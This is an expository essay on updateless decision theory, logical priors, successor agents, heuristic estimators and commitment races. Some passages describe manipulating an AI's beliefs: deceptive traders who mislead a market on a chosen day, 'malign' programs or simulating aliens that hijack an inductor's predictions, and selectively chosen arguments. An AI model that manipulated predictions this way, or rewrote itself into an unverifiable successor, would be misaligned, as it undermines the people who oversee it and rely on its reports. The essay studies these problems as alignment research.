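An agent that selects policies chooses again for every problem, and it may choose differently on a faster computer. To avoid this, it could pick a single program at the start to govern everything it later computes and does, and never compare that program with others again.

### A belief state that the agent uses once

An agent with Christiano's small prior, the finite belief state that Benson-Tilsen contrasts with a thin prior, chooses one program and hands over to it. Only the chain of computations that the prior starts can correct the prior, so the agent's beliefs change later only if its first choice provides for that.

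Suppose the belief state assigns probability 1/2 to each value of a binary digit of pi. It also contains the facts that program f calculates the digit and that Omega predicts correctly. The agent expects Omega's usual offer and a separate bet that pays $100 for naming the digit. Running f costs $10.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Run f, name its output in the bet, pay Omega if asked | 100 + 4,950 − 10 = $5,040 |
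| Guess in the bet, pay Omega if asked | 50 + 4,950 = $5,000 |
| Run f, name its output in the bet, refuse Omega | 100 − 10 = $90 |

The agent starts the program worth $5,040. If f prints 0, the agent wins the bet and hands Omega $100. By then the agent knows that it gains nothing by paying, but the program has no step that compares paying with refusing.

A mistake in the belief state can last just as long. If the agent wrongly believes that Omega is a fraud, it refuses permanently, unless the program it chose happens to check whether that belief is true.

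### Son of X

Benson-Tilsen notes that the small prior is roughly the idea of "Son of X", a name for whatever an agent of type X would turn itself into if it could. The usual example is causal decision theory. Agents that follow it take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the contents are already settled when they choose. But if such an agent learns on Monday that the predictor will examine it on Tuesday, it will rewrite itself to take only the closed box, because doing so will cause the predictor to put the million in that box.

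If the predictor had examined it on Sunday, the rewriting could not affect what is in the box, and the successor would still take both. Son of X therefore keeps some of X's faults. A commenter on Garrabrant's discussion of the idea made the general complaint that the successor ignores counterfactuals that don't lie in the future of the rewriting. The commenter found it even less clear how rewriting would deal with uncertainty about calculations.

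The agent doesn't have to foresee each problem. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a "meta-commitment" to always act the way the agent would have wanted to commit to acting if it had known about the problem when it made the meta-commitment.

Garrabrant argues that being updateless about logic is equivalent to being the "son" of a weaker agent, meaning an agent that the weaker one built. An agent is itself a computation, so it can't ignore all computations, but it can choose its policy using a small amount of computation and treat the result of every harder calculation as something it will observe later. Such a policy would normally be a table that pairs each possible result with an action, but a program that calculates the results and looks up the action does the same job. Conversely, any program is equivalent to a table whose only input is the program's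 output and whose rule is to take the action that the program outputs. The weak agent is therefore choosing which program to run once it has more resources, which is also what an agent does when it builds a son.

This leaves open how the weak agent makes its choice and how long it should think first. Wei Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011, saw the same trade-off in the second question as in policy selection. He also feared an arms race in which AI developers would each shorten this first stage so that their system could commit before the others. Garrabrant hoped to leave the stopping time as a parameter and prove that the agent does well if the stopping time is large enough and the problems are far enough in the future. He conceded that this would only show what a solution would look like.

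### Why the stability says so little

The successor is stable almost by definition. The agent picks the program it prefers at the moment of choice and makes no further comparison. If that program later rewrites itself, the rewriting is a step in the program the agent chose. A program that prints zeros forever would be stable in the same sense if it had ranked highest under the agent's belief state.

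This is why Benson-Tilsen thinks an analyst learns so little from such stability. Garrabrant similarly complains that to predict the behaviour of Son of X, we have to work out what X would build and then what that program would do, and we probably understand the program much less well than we understand X. He adds that anyone with good reasons to like the successor would have given it its own name.

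A reader answered that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. The reader agreed that the indirection is unsatisfying for theorists but saw no reason it would make X dangerous to build.

This reply treats trust as all or nothing, but an agent may choose well between $5 and $10, where it has a record of results, and badly between programs it has never run. Everything later also depends on the choice of successor, which the agent makes with its earliest beliefs. The reply does show that the indirection adds no danger if X is good at choosing programs, but that would have to be shown separately, because reflective stability does not establish it.

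Most of Benson-Tilsen's complaint does not apply to his exception, a small prior that can learn and that people understand well. If a known rule determines the agent's beliefs ten years later from the original state, an analyst can reason from those beliefs directly, much as with a thin prior. The list of probabilities in the example above is simple enough to understand, but it covers only one digit and two bets.

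### Passing control to a table or to a program

Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why updatelessness is harder for logical facts than for empirical ones. "Robust delegation" is the problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to do what it wants. In the usual models of updateless choice, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only from observations. Because it never becomes more capable, it can write out a policy at the start for its later selves to follow blindly. An agent that learns logic does become more capable over time. Its first version can't hold a policy that covers every logical discovery, so it chooses a complicated program and defers to it without understanding how it reasons.

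The contrast holds for ideal agents, but it makes observations look easier to handle than they are for limited agents. Ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 possible outcomes. If the agent can pay or refuse after each outcome, there are 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits. With thirty observations, the table for a single policy has about a billion rows, and a limited agent can't write it out even if every observation is a coin toss.

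Some logical discoveries don't require a complicated successor. In the mugging with a digit of pi, the policy has two rules, "if the digit is 0, pay" and "if it is 1, collect", and the first agent understands both. How hard it is to hand over control depends on how complicated a good response is compared with the agent that chooses it.

The remaining difference is that an agent never learns how a coin fell by working out a row of the table, but it may learn a digit of pi, which would change the probabilities it was using to score the row.

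The first agent also can't count on being able to check its successor. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a proposed successor would do at least as well as the present agent. Someone could write a successor that runs the checker on its own code, gives away all its money if the answer is yes, and acts exactly like the present agent if the answer is no, so either answer would be wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses self-referring programs to establish limits on verifying self-modifications. It concludes that only restrictions on computation, such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals, can remove these limits, and that better proxy measures can't.

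For example, if successors are limited to 1,000 steps and the checker needs 10,000, no successor can consult the checker before it acts. But the agent doing the checking then has more computing time than its successor, which is the reverse of Garrabrant's situation. The impossibility applies only to a checker for all programs, so an agent could still trust a particular successor on general grounds, without predicting what it will do.

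### When a property carries over to successors

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for such grounds. In their terms, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, relative to a stated range of possible modifications. The word comes from tiles that repeat across a plane.

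Earlier work on tiling studied agents that act only on proofs. Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble at Troll Bridge, is a serious obstacle for such agents. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this with agents that maximise expected utility, and call their results mathematical sketches.

Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that picks a whole policy at once. Suppose that under one policy the agent rewires itself on Monday to pay Omega on Friday. Under the effective version of that policy, the agent only pretends to rewire itself on Monday, then pays on Friday. If the problem is fair, meaning that utility depends only on effective behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the one that involves rewiring.

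Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so no decision depends on trusting another. They also consider it infeasible to build powerful agents that choose every response in one big computation. They want results that satisfy the Vingean Principle, under which an agent must be able to trust a successor without knowing in advance what it will do.

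The older UDT 1.0 comes closer, because it chooses one response at a time:

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E[u | π*(o) = a]

Here o is the current observation, π* is the agent's own policy, u is utility, and the expectation uses the prior. An agent that follows this rule can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone has an agent press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and has it choose again. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. If the agent assigns probability r to pressing red on the other try, it expects 5r dollars from red and 10(1 − r) from green, so it presses red when r exceeds 2/3. It may do this both times and get $5 instead of $10, in which case it would want to rewire itself.

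One theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes these cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good individually. Demski and colleagues raise an objection to their own theorem: the agent trusts itself only because they assumed that it considers its decisions good.

Their main theorem replaces this with five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
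- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to, given that it would respond in the new way anyway.
- The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will pick.
- It is certain that its best response to the other observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- It expects "whichever response is best" to be worth at least as much as the best response actually is.

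Suppose the agent considers rewiring itself on Monday to force a response on Friday. The rewiring can't be worth more than the best pair of responses for the two days. By the last assumption, the agent can get at least that value by choosing well on Monday and leaving Friday to "whichever response is best". By the assumptions about coordination and the UDT 1.0 rule, it expects to choose that best response on Friday, so it gains nothing by forcing one.

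The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and it almost violates the Vingean Principle. Suppose the best pair is worth $10, but the agent expects only $9 from leaving Friday's choice to its later self, because that self might miscalculate. The agent may then pay up to $1 to force the response. An appendix reaches the same conclusion from a simpler assumption of this kind, but only if learning one of the agent's responses never changes which response is best elsewhere.

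### Agents that are uncertain about their own calculations

These theorems don't cover agents that are uncertain about logic. They assume the agent has one fixed probability distribution, which it can apply to its own expectations without error. A thin prior was meant to supply that distribution. An agent that permanently gave the digit of pi a probability of 1/2 would have no reason to rewire itself before meeting Omega, since its later self would use the same 1/2.

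In *Seeking Collaborators*, the plan for this research, Demski credits Eisenstat with an older, limited result for logical inductors. If the agent is good enough at judging situations it would not normally get into, it eventually trusts its own choices over any sequence of actions that an efficient program can print in advance. The guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps ahead. The sequences can't respond to the environment or to the inductor's prices, and utility depends only on what the agent does, so the model can't include a predictor. The agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model can't express the mugging with a digit of pi. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* lists conditions for more general environments. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit, but the paper warns that its proof may have serious problems.

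Demski and colleagues conjecture a theorem for logically uncertain agents but don't prove it. One obstacle is that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent shouldn't always be bound by them. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses and then makes the real one. On heads it asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Paying is worthwhile as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11.

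After twenty practice tosses that all land heads, that probability is 21/22, or about 0.955. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should refuse. If Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay. So an updateless agent uses the evidence when Omega's counterfactual holds that evidence fixed, as in Appel's example with the helper bit. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to treat the results of its thinking the same way, but don't know how to achieve this.

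They also need to specify what such an agent observes, and they propose that it observes its entire state of belief. A logical inductor can't handle this directly, because a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence it prices today. In unpublished work, Eisenstat prices these long sentences by requiring that the agent's probability today for a sentence, conditional on tomorrow's price list being Q, equal that sentence's price in Q.

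Suppose a sentence costs 50 cents today and will cost either 40 or 90 cents tomorrow. Tomorrow's two possible price lists must have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50. When one of the lists arrives, prices change by ordinary conditioning. An agent could therefore keep the first day's distribution as a fixed prior and treat all its later thinking as evidence.

This rule has the form that Benson-Tilsen asked for, but its content is still missing. It even allows an agent to be certain that prices will never change, and so to give every actual change probability zero. The agent must also use its early beliefs to estimate sensibly what each response to a price list would lead to. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further constraints would help: the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general statement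 should believe its instances, including those too long for the inductor to price.

An unrefereed follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent undervalue "whichever response is best" by some amount ε, and claims that a self-modification can then look better by at most ε. It also argues that if the agent learns the values of its responses over many rounds, the average error shrinks to zero, given further assumptions about how the agent's choices affect each other.

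An average can shrink while the errors continue. An agent that errs only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops erring, but its error rate falls to 1% by round 10,000 and keeps falling. A single error can do lasting harm if it leads to a permanent modification. Demski and colleagues had already noted that an agent can't learn how good permanent modifications are, because it never sees all their consequences.

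The follow-up also uses a single round's prices to compare keeping the policy with modifying it, and assumes that the successor's later choices will follow those same prices. In the mugging with a digit of pi, the conflict arises because the later agent uses later prices. The argument therefore assumes the updatelessness that a thin prior was supposed to provide.

Demski has meanwhile turned to agents that do update. According to his profile (*Abram Demski*) at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, perfecting decision theory is now a lower priority for him. He now models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

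## Estimates that use only the arguments they are given

Demski asks when one logical inductor should trust another. A simpler, related question is when anyone should trust the prices of a single logical inductor. In a reply to Benson-Tilsen, Christiano raised a worry about traders that predict badly on purpose, which applies even if nobody uses the prices to choose policies.

### Traders with goals of their own

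The simplified market in which one trader calculates digits of pi shows the damage such a trader could do. After 13 digits, the trader owns $98.81 of the market's $100. Suppose the fourteenth digit is 0, and someone will make an important decision based on the price of "the digit is 1". If the trader is honest, it pushes that price down to 0.006. If it wants the wrong decision, it can bet all its money on the false claim, which makes the price 0.994. It goes bankrupt the next day, but by then the decision may be irreversible.

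No trader can afford such losses forever, so the guarantees about the limit still hold. But an agent has to act on a particular day's prices.

Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how programs with goals could gain influence over a related method, Solomonoff's theory of prediction. In her example, people give an inductor sensor readings and ask it to predict the next bits. A person in a sealed room will produce those bits after thinking for a year, so a good prediction would reveal the person's conclusions a year early.

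Some of the programs that could have produced the readings contain intelligent beings. These beings could work out that someone is using an inductor with this particular prior, match the readings so far, and then continue with whatever bits serve their goals. Solomonoff's method has no defence against this because it can't draw the same inference about its own situation.

An inductor that reasons about its place in the universe could draw the inference, but Taylor describes another way to attack such an inductor. Alien civilisations could guess the readings, build many copies of the inductor, and feed each one the readings followed by a message of their choice. If aliens run 99 of the 100 inductors that receive these readings, an inductor that assigns equal probability to being each of them gives the aliens' message a probability of 99%. Learning to recognise simulations would not help, because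 the aliens could use real planets as "zoos".

Taylor considered giving more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe. If there are 99 alien copies and the original counts for 1,000 times as much as each of them, the original's share of the weight is 1,000/1,099, or 91%. But someone has to decide in advance which parts of the universe matter. If the aliens manipulate the measure so that each copy counts half as much as the original, the original's share falls to about 2%. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting the measure right.

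She also doubts that penalising slow programs would be enough, since a program might reason about the aliens in the abstract without simulating their world. A commenter objects that the program would still have to simulate them to determine which message they chose. Another points out that a malicious program loses weight whenever it predicts wrongly, so an attacker would design it to predict well until late. The dishonest calculator similarly builds its wealth with 13 correct bets.

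The alien scenarios are speculative, and a market of traders is a different kind of inductor. But both kinds of inductor give influence to programs with good records, whatever reasoning produced those records. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the problem about belief is probably more widely useful, for example in using information about how an AI system reached its answers to oversee it. He still found the decision problem compelling because of the paradox of a changing caring measure.

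### A list of arguments instead of a market

Christiano later worked on a design in which every consideration is explicit. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments and returns a best guess,

G(X | π₁, π₂, ..., πₙ)

Similarly, a proof checker checks the proof it is given and doesn't search for others. But it gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, while a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even when it is given no arguments.

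Christiano, Neyman and Xu do not mention thin priors. They want to analyse neural networks, for instance to estimate the chance of failures too rare to show up in tests. We therefore have to infer from their definitions how their work compares with Benson-Tilsen's requirements.

Under the presumption of independence, the estimator multiplies the probabilities of two events if no argument on the list connects them. For example, by the prime number theorem, a whole number near 10^100 has a 1/ln(10^100), or about 1/230, chance of being prime. Half of whole numbers are odd, and they include every prime except 2, so learning that the number is odd doubles the chance. Two thirds of whole numbers are not multiples of 3, so learning that the number is not a multiple of 3 multiplies the chance by 3/2.

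| Arguments on the list, besides the prime number theorem | Estimated chance that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43% |
| It is odd | 0.87% |
| It is odd, and 3 does not divide it | 1.30% |
| 3 does not divide it | 0.65% |

Anyone can remove an argument from the estimator's list and recover the earlier estimate. Removing the second argument from the third row brings back 0.87%, and removing the first instead gives the estimate in the last row. A logical inductor has no such list. A computer can quickly test whether a number of this size is prime, but this estimator doesn't use the result unless someone adds the test to its list.

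The estimates can change drastically when a new argument is added. If x and x + 2 are independently prime with probability 1/ln N each, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, and infinitely many in all. By the same reasoning, there should be infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and the estimated probability that there are infinitely many has to fall from 100% to 0. Conditioning can't correct such a mistake in an ordinary prior. According to Christiano, Neyman and Xu, the estimates reflect the uncertainty due to chance, but not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

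A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. The same paper estimates the probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers, starting at 2.8%. Checking that there is no solution when the larger of a and b is 6 lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so many of the apparent chances for a solution are repeats. Accounting for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two arguments about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 1.7% and 2.2%. Fermat's last theorem shows that there is no solution, so these two arguments moved the estimate away from the truth.

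### Six properties that no known estimator combines

Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times that of Y.
- Estimates respect proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever else is on the list.
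- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or connects two quantities.

A crude estimator that takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity can violate linearity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. For each of the four possible combinations, people can prove only that its probability lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each one 1/2. The four estimates add up to 2, although exactly one combination must occur.

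The authors' best attempt, cumulant propagation, follows a calculation step by step and keeps track of selected correlations between its parts. It treats every correlation it isn't tracking as zero. It has all the properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each average 0, and their squares each average 1. The list shows that XY and YZ both average 0.9, but contains nothing about XZ. The estimator puts the average of XZ at 0, so its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

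1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

But a square can't be negative. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would be consistent with the proof but would break linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. It would also discard the information that produced the negative number.

Maximum entropy, the principle for which Benson-Tilsen wanted a logical equivalent, gives a better default here. It sets the average of XZ to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. The authors think this is probably the right answer. But for correlations among more variables, they know of no similar fix that avoids an exponential increase in computing time, and in some cases no maximum-entropy distribution exists.

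They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they had found none even for simple logical circuits, the test case they recommend.

### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, still treat the general estimator as hypothetical and look for further properties that might determine it. In their example, it estimates the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, each should average 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90, and all twenty proofs together give the true value, 78.

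Before reading the second proof, the estimator should not be able to tell which way that proof will move its estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues express this as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where Π′ is part of the longer list Π. With only the first proof on its list, the estimator's guess at its two-proof estimate should be 90.5, although the actual figure will be 90. It has to answer a question about the second proof without using that proof. Benson-Tilsen asks for something similar when he wants an agent to reason about a computation without learning its result.

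The equation is too easy to satisfy, however. An estimator could recognise questions about its own later estimates and answer them with its current one, as a special case. The authors therefore try a condition that doesn't involve self-reference. Over a known distribution of quantities Y, the estimator's error should be uncorrelated with a given predictor X:

average of (Y − G(Y)) × X = 0

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers that average 0. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so anyone who knows c₁ can improve it by adding 2c₁. An estimator that meets the condition for c₁ already includes this correction.

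This condition is hard to meet when an estimator has to combine arguments. In one test case, the quantity to be estimated is an enormous sum, and each argument supplies some of its terms. The most direct way to combine two arguments is to add them with suitable weights. Finding the exact weights requires counting the terms the arguments share, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that this can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They conjecture that no fast method of any kind combines such arguments exactly. Random sampling gives good approximations, but it may take very long when the arguments overlap heavily.

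In their second test case, a rule that meets the condition sometimes returns a negative estimate for a sum of products of positive numbers. A more natural rule avoids this but fails the condition. They conclude that the condition is unlikely to be the right way to make their principle precise.

### Choosing which arguments to show

An estimator that uses only an explicit list of arguments gives no weight to track records, so a trader can't mislead people by first building up a good one. But whoever supplies the arguments can still choose them to mislead.

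Suppose a sum has 100 terms, of which 55 are +1 and 45 are −1, so its true value is 10. With no information about the signs, the estimator starts at 0. Someone who correctly calculates only the negative terms for it can bring the estimate down to −45. Demski's troll does much the same by announcing only the theorems that count against a sentence.

In this example, selective arguments stop distorting the estimate once all 100 terms are on the list, whatever their order. But Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe infinite sums with a finite value for which a selective arguer can push the estimate up or down forever. Even if a quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, its estimate may keep swinging between those bounds without settling.

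A debate between two opponents doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 33 terms are +2 and 66 are −1, so their sum is 0. If one side reveals a positive term each turn and the other a negative term, the estimate is 33 after 33 turns each, because the side with the larger terms moves the estimate further each turn.

To correct for this, an agent would need beliefs about how someone chose the arguments, which a heuristic estimator doesn't have. Eisenstat's prior includes such beliefs, but only about an announcer who draws sentences at random. The authors hope that estimates swing endlessly only for badly behaved quantities. If this happened for all quantities, the project of formalising these arguments would be in doubt.

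### Heuristic estimators as thin priors

A heuristic estimator separates computing from learning more cleanly than a market does. Suppose an agent's list contains two arguments, one showing that program f calculates a distant digit of pi, and the other that Omega's program pays out if the digit is 1 and the agent's policy is to pay. Neither argument favours 0 or 1, so the estimated probability of each stays at 1/2 and the paying policy is worth $4,950. The agent can think about this list for years without changing that figure. If it later runs f and gets a 0, it can record the calculation on a second list for answering questions about the digit, and keep using the first list to score policies.

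The digit can still affect the estimate in other ways. A complete record of Omega's program running would show how the payout depends on the policy, but if the program calculates the digit, the record contains it. The agent needs an argument that shows this dependence without including the digit. The choice of arguments can also depend on the digit. If the agent learns that the digit is 0 and then keeps only arguments that make paying look bad, the digit affects its policy even though no argument mentions it. To prevent this, the agent has to fix the list of arguments, or a rule for extending it, before it learns the digit.

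The difficulty of combining arguments creates a third way for the agent to learn the fact it is estimating. An estimator that calculates the overlap between two arguments more and more accurately may end up computing how many solutions a formula has. If Omega is betting on that formula, the agent has learned the answer by refining its estimate. Eisenstat's prior has the same weakness with large truth tables.

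The agent's knowledge of its policies' consequences is limited to what the list contains. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues stress that an estimator's output is only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given, and that the estimator does not produce arguments itself. The agent would need a separate procedure to find them. If that procedure is a market or some other learner, the hidden reasoning happens during the search for arguments.

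A heuristic estimator can take any completed calculation as an argument, but the kind Christiano, Neyman and Xu want does not generalise from examples. Suppose a sum has 2^256 terms, each with a default estimate of 0, and 1,000 terms chosen at random all turn out to be 7. A logical inductor could learn to predict 7 for the rest. The heuristic estimator adds 7,000 to its estimate of the sum and still predicts an average of 0 for the remaining terms. Christiano, Neyman and Xu leave out this kind of learning because they want estimates that show why a result holds. They think a logical inductor, by contrast, would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when first given the argument about densities, but would learn to rely on such arguments after they had predicted well.

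A general estimator would be thin rather than small, since one rule would cover every list of arguments, and an analyst could read the list to see what the agent's beliefs are based on. It would also have the more general of Benson-Tilsen's two forms, with separate beliefs for each set of results. Cumulant propagation doesn't meet the requirements of even that form, because its estimate of the probability that a logical circuit outputs 1 is sometimes below 0 or above 1, and an agent can't use such numbers to weigh its policies.

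## Whether an agent should ignore what it learns about mathematics

A heuristic estimator would let an agent leave a digit of pi out of the arguments it uses to score policies. Benson-Tilsen's requirement of updatelessness assumes that the agent should want to do this. Demski and others who spent years working on updateless decision theory have come to doubt that it should, at least for logical facts.

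### The gain in advance and stability over time

Before anyone calculates the digit, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950, so the agent wants to be one that pays. A reader of Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* based the whole argument on this point. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would accept an offer today to be rewritten so that it pays tomorrow. The reader therefore saw no point in studying theories that lack reflective stability, since an AI would soon discard them.

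An agent can be stable in a weaker sense without paying in the mugging. In what philosophers call sophisticated choice, an agent predicts what it will later want to do and plans around it. Here it foresees that it will refuse to pay, so it plans to refuse and then does. Its acts always match its plans, so it is consistent over time in the usual academic sense. Wei Dai pointed out that such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could, so it isn't reflectively stable. A commenter answered that counting this against a decision theory begs the question, because someone first has to show that needing commitments is a fault.

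*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* raises a related difficulty. An agent that acts updatelessly when updating would recommend something else is, roughly, doing something bad by its own current judgment. The $4,950 was a good reason to become an agent that pays, but an agent that never became one needs some other reason to pay once it has calculated a 0.

### A prior that no evidence can correct

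In his 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness, Demski describes Omega returning every week for fifty years with the same digit. An updateless agent would hand over about $260,000 in total because in another world it would have received $26 million. Some readers accepted this outcome. One of them noted that an ordinary bet has the same structure, since the loser gains nothing by paying unless someone enforces the debt. Demski later conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition.

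He thinks his "lizard world" is more convincing. Suppose an agent's prior gives some weight ε to waking up in a world run by lizards, who value updating for its own sake. They pay a reward R to any agent whose policy on Earth is to refuse Omega. The agent then refuses if

ε × R > (1 − ε) × 4,950

A reward of $5,000 is enough if ε is 1/2, but it takes about $5 billion if ε is one in a million. Knowing for certain that it is on Earth doesn't help the agent, because it scores its policies with the original weights. The agent would hop on one foot for the rest of its life if the lizards rewarded that instead.

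An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many possible worlds, and a broad prior is likely to contain such hypotheses. Wei Dai objected that agents that update have the same trouble, since they may believe in a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that an updateless agent has this problem with the god, who belongs to the world it is in, and also with the lizards, who belong to a world it has already ruled out.

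Another reader argued that for every lizard that rewards an act, there may be one that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger, but he doubts that the rewards and punishments all cancel out. He still expects many situations where such an agent responds more to imaginary worlds than to what it knows about its own world.

Demski argues that an agent has to trust its prior only over alternatives it can write out in full. This answers a possible argument for the requirement, that an agent has to trust its prior because the prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Alice can believe that Bob's probabilities are better than hers without knowing what they are, and she can believe the same about her own future probabilities. An ideal updateless agent could therefore adopt the policy "follow my later beliefs where they are better". But evaluating that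 policy properly requires an early prior that covers every way the later beliefs might turn out, and those beliefs may be as large as the prior or larger.

### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes cases by who receives the gain. His example of the all-upside type is Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent that makes the choice also collects the money. It gets $1 million instead of $1,000 by settling early on a policy of taking only the closed box.

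Counterfactual mugging is his example of the mixed-upside type. The agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in. Whether paying is a good policy depends entirely on the prior.

A reader replied that the gains go to different possible selves in both cases. Demski agreed, and restated the distinction in terms of risk. In the all-upside case, the early policy is better however the probabilities shift, so the agent can adopt it without knowing which prior is correct, whereas in the mugging the agent is gambling on a probability. The distinction matters more for mathematics than for coins, because it isn't clear what an agent's "real" prior about a calculation is.

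Demski expects mixed-upside updatelessness to fall apart under logical uncertainty because there is no natural point at which to stop reasoning. He imagines a mugging about whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is near 10^100, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. The number is in fact not prime. The value of the paying policy depends on how much the agent works out before choosing:

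| What the agent takes into account | Probability that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| How common primes are at this size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| Also that the number is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | 1.30% | $32 |
| A complete test | 0% | −$100 |

The agent refuses to pay after a little reasoning, pays after slightly more, and refuses again after a complete test. Demski wants an agent to be ignorant enough to pay but not so ignorant that it misunderstands the problem and acts randomly, and he sees no clear line between these two levels of ignorance. A thin prior would draw a line because it contains a fixed set of facts, but someone would have to decide whether to include divisibility by 3.

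The prior should also reflect how Omega picks its questions. If Omega chooses true and false statements equally often, an agent that always pays gains $4,950 a round on average. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers a prize if they are true, the same agent loses $100 every time. One commenter on the post concluded that an agent shouldn't pay such an Omega, even if the agent is uncertain beforehand whether the statements are true.

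Another commenter tried to make the mugging precise with an agent that looks for short proofs and a predictor that can find longer ones. The agent pays, but only because it can't establish what happens if it refuses. For all it knows, the predictor can prove the digit's value. The predictor could then also prove that the agent would have paid had the digit been different, because anything follows from a false assumption, so it would reward every agent. An agent that can't calculate the digit also can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate. Demski replied that a logical inductor could learn from experience which digits are hard.

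He suggests using two mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly and one that gives a weaker guarantee for the rest. In a later comment he says he still thinks in these terms, but that the distinction has not yet led to significant results.

### When several agents try to commit first

With more than one agent, ignoring information can be harmful even if every prior is sensible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose a driver loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 by swerving when the other drives on, and loses nothing by driving on when the other swerves. An updateless driver does well against an opponent that reacts to what it sees, because it commits to driving on and the opponent swerves.

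*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* covers the case where both drivers are updateless. Each wants to choose its policy before the other does, and before learning anything that might make it swerve. Demski calls this a race to make the most uninformed decision. Suppose each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will swerve in response to a commitment. Each then expects to lose 0.5 by committing and 1 by swerving, so both commit and both lose 10.

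As the race speeds up, the agent has to choose sooner and with reasoning simple enough for its opponent to predict, even though choosing a whole policy is more complicated than choosing a single act. Updateless players have also given up the past experience that ordinary players can use to guess which outcome the others are heading for.

A single agent can coordinate with its other possible selves because they all start from the same prior. Separate agents usually have similar beliefs only because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. If each agent ignores what it has learned, we have no reason to expect their priors to match.

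Learning doesn't fully solve the problem, because when players meet repeatedly, cooperation can become stable, but so can many bad outcomes. Demski presents all this as intuition and says it is far from a proof. One commenter thinks no theory could solve the problem, since the best way to play always depends on who the other players are.

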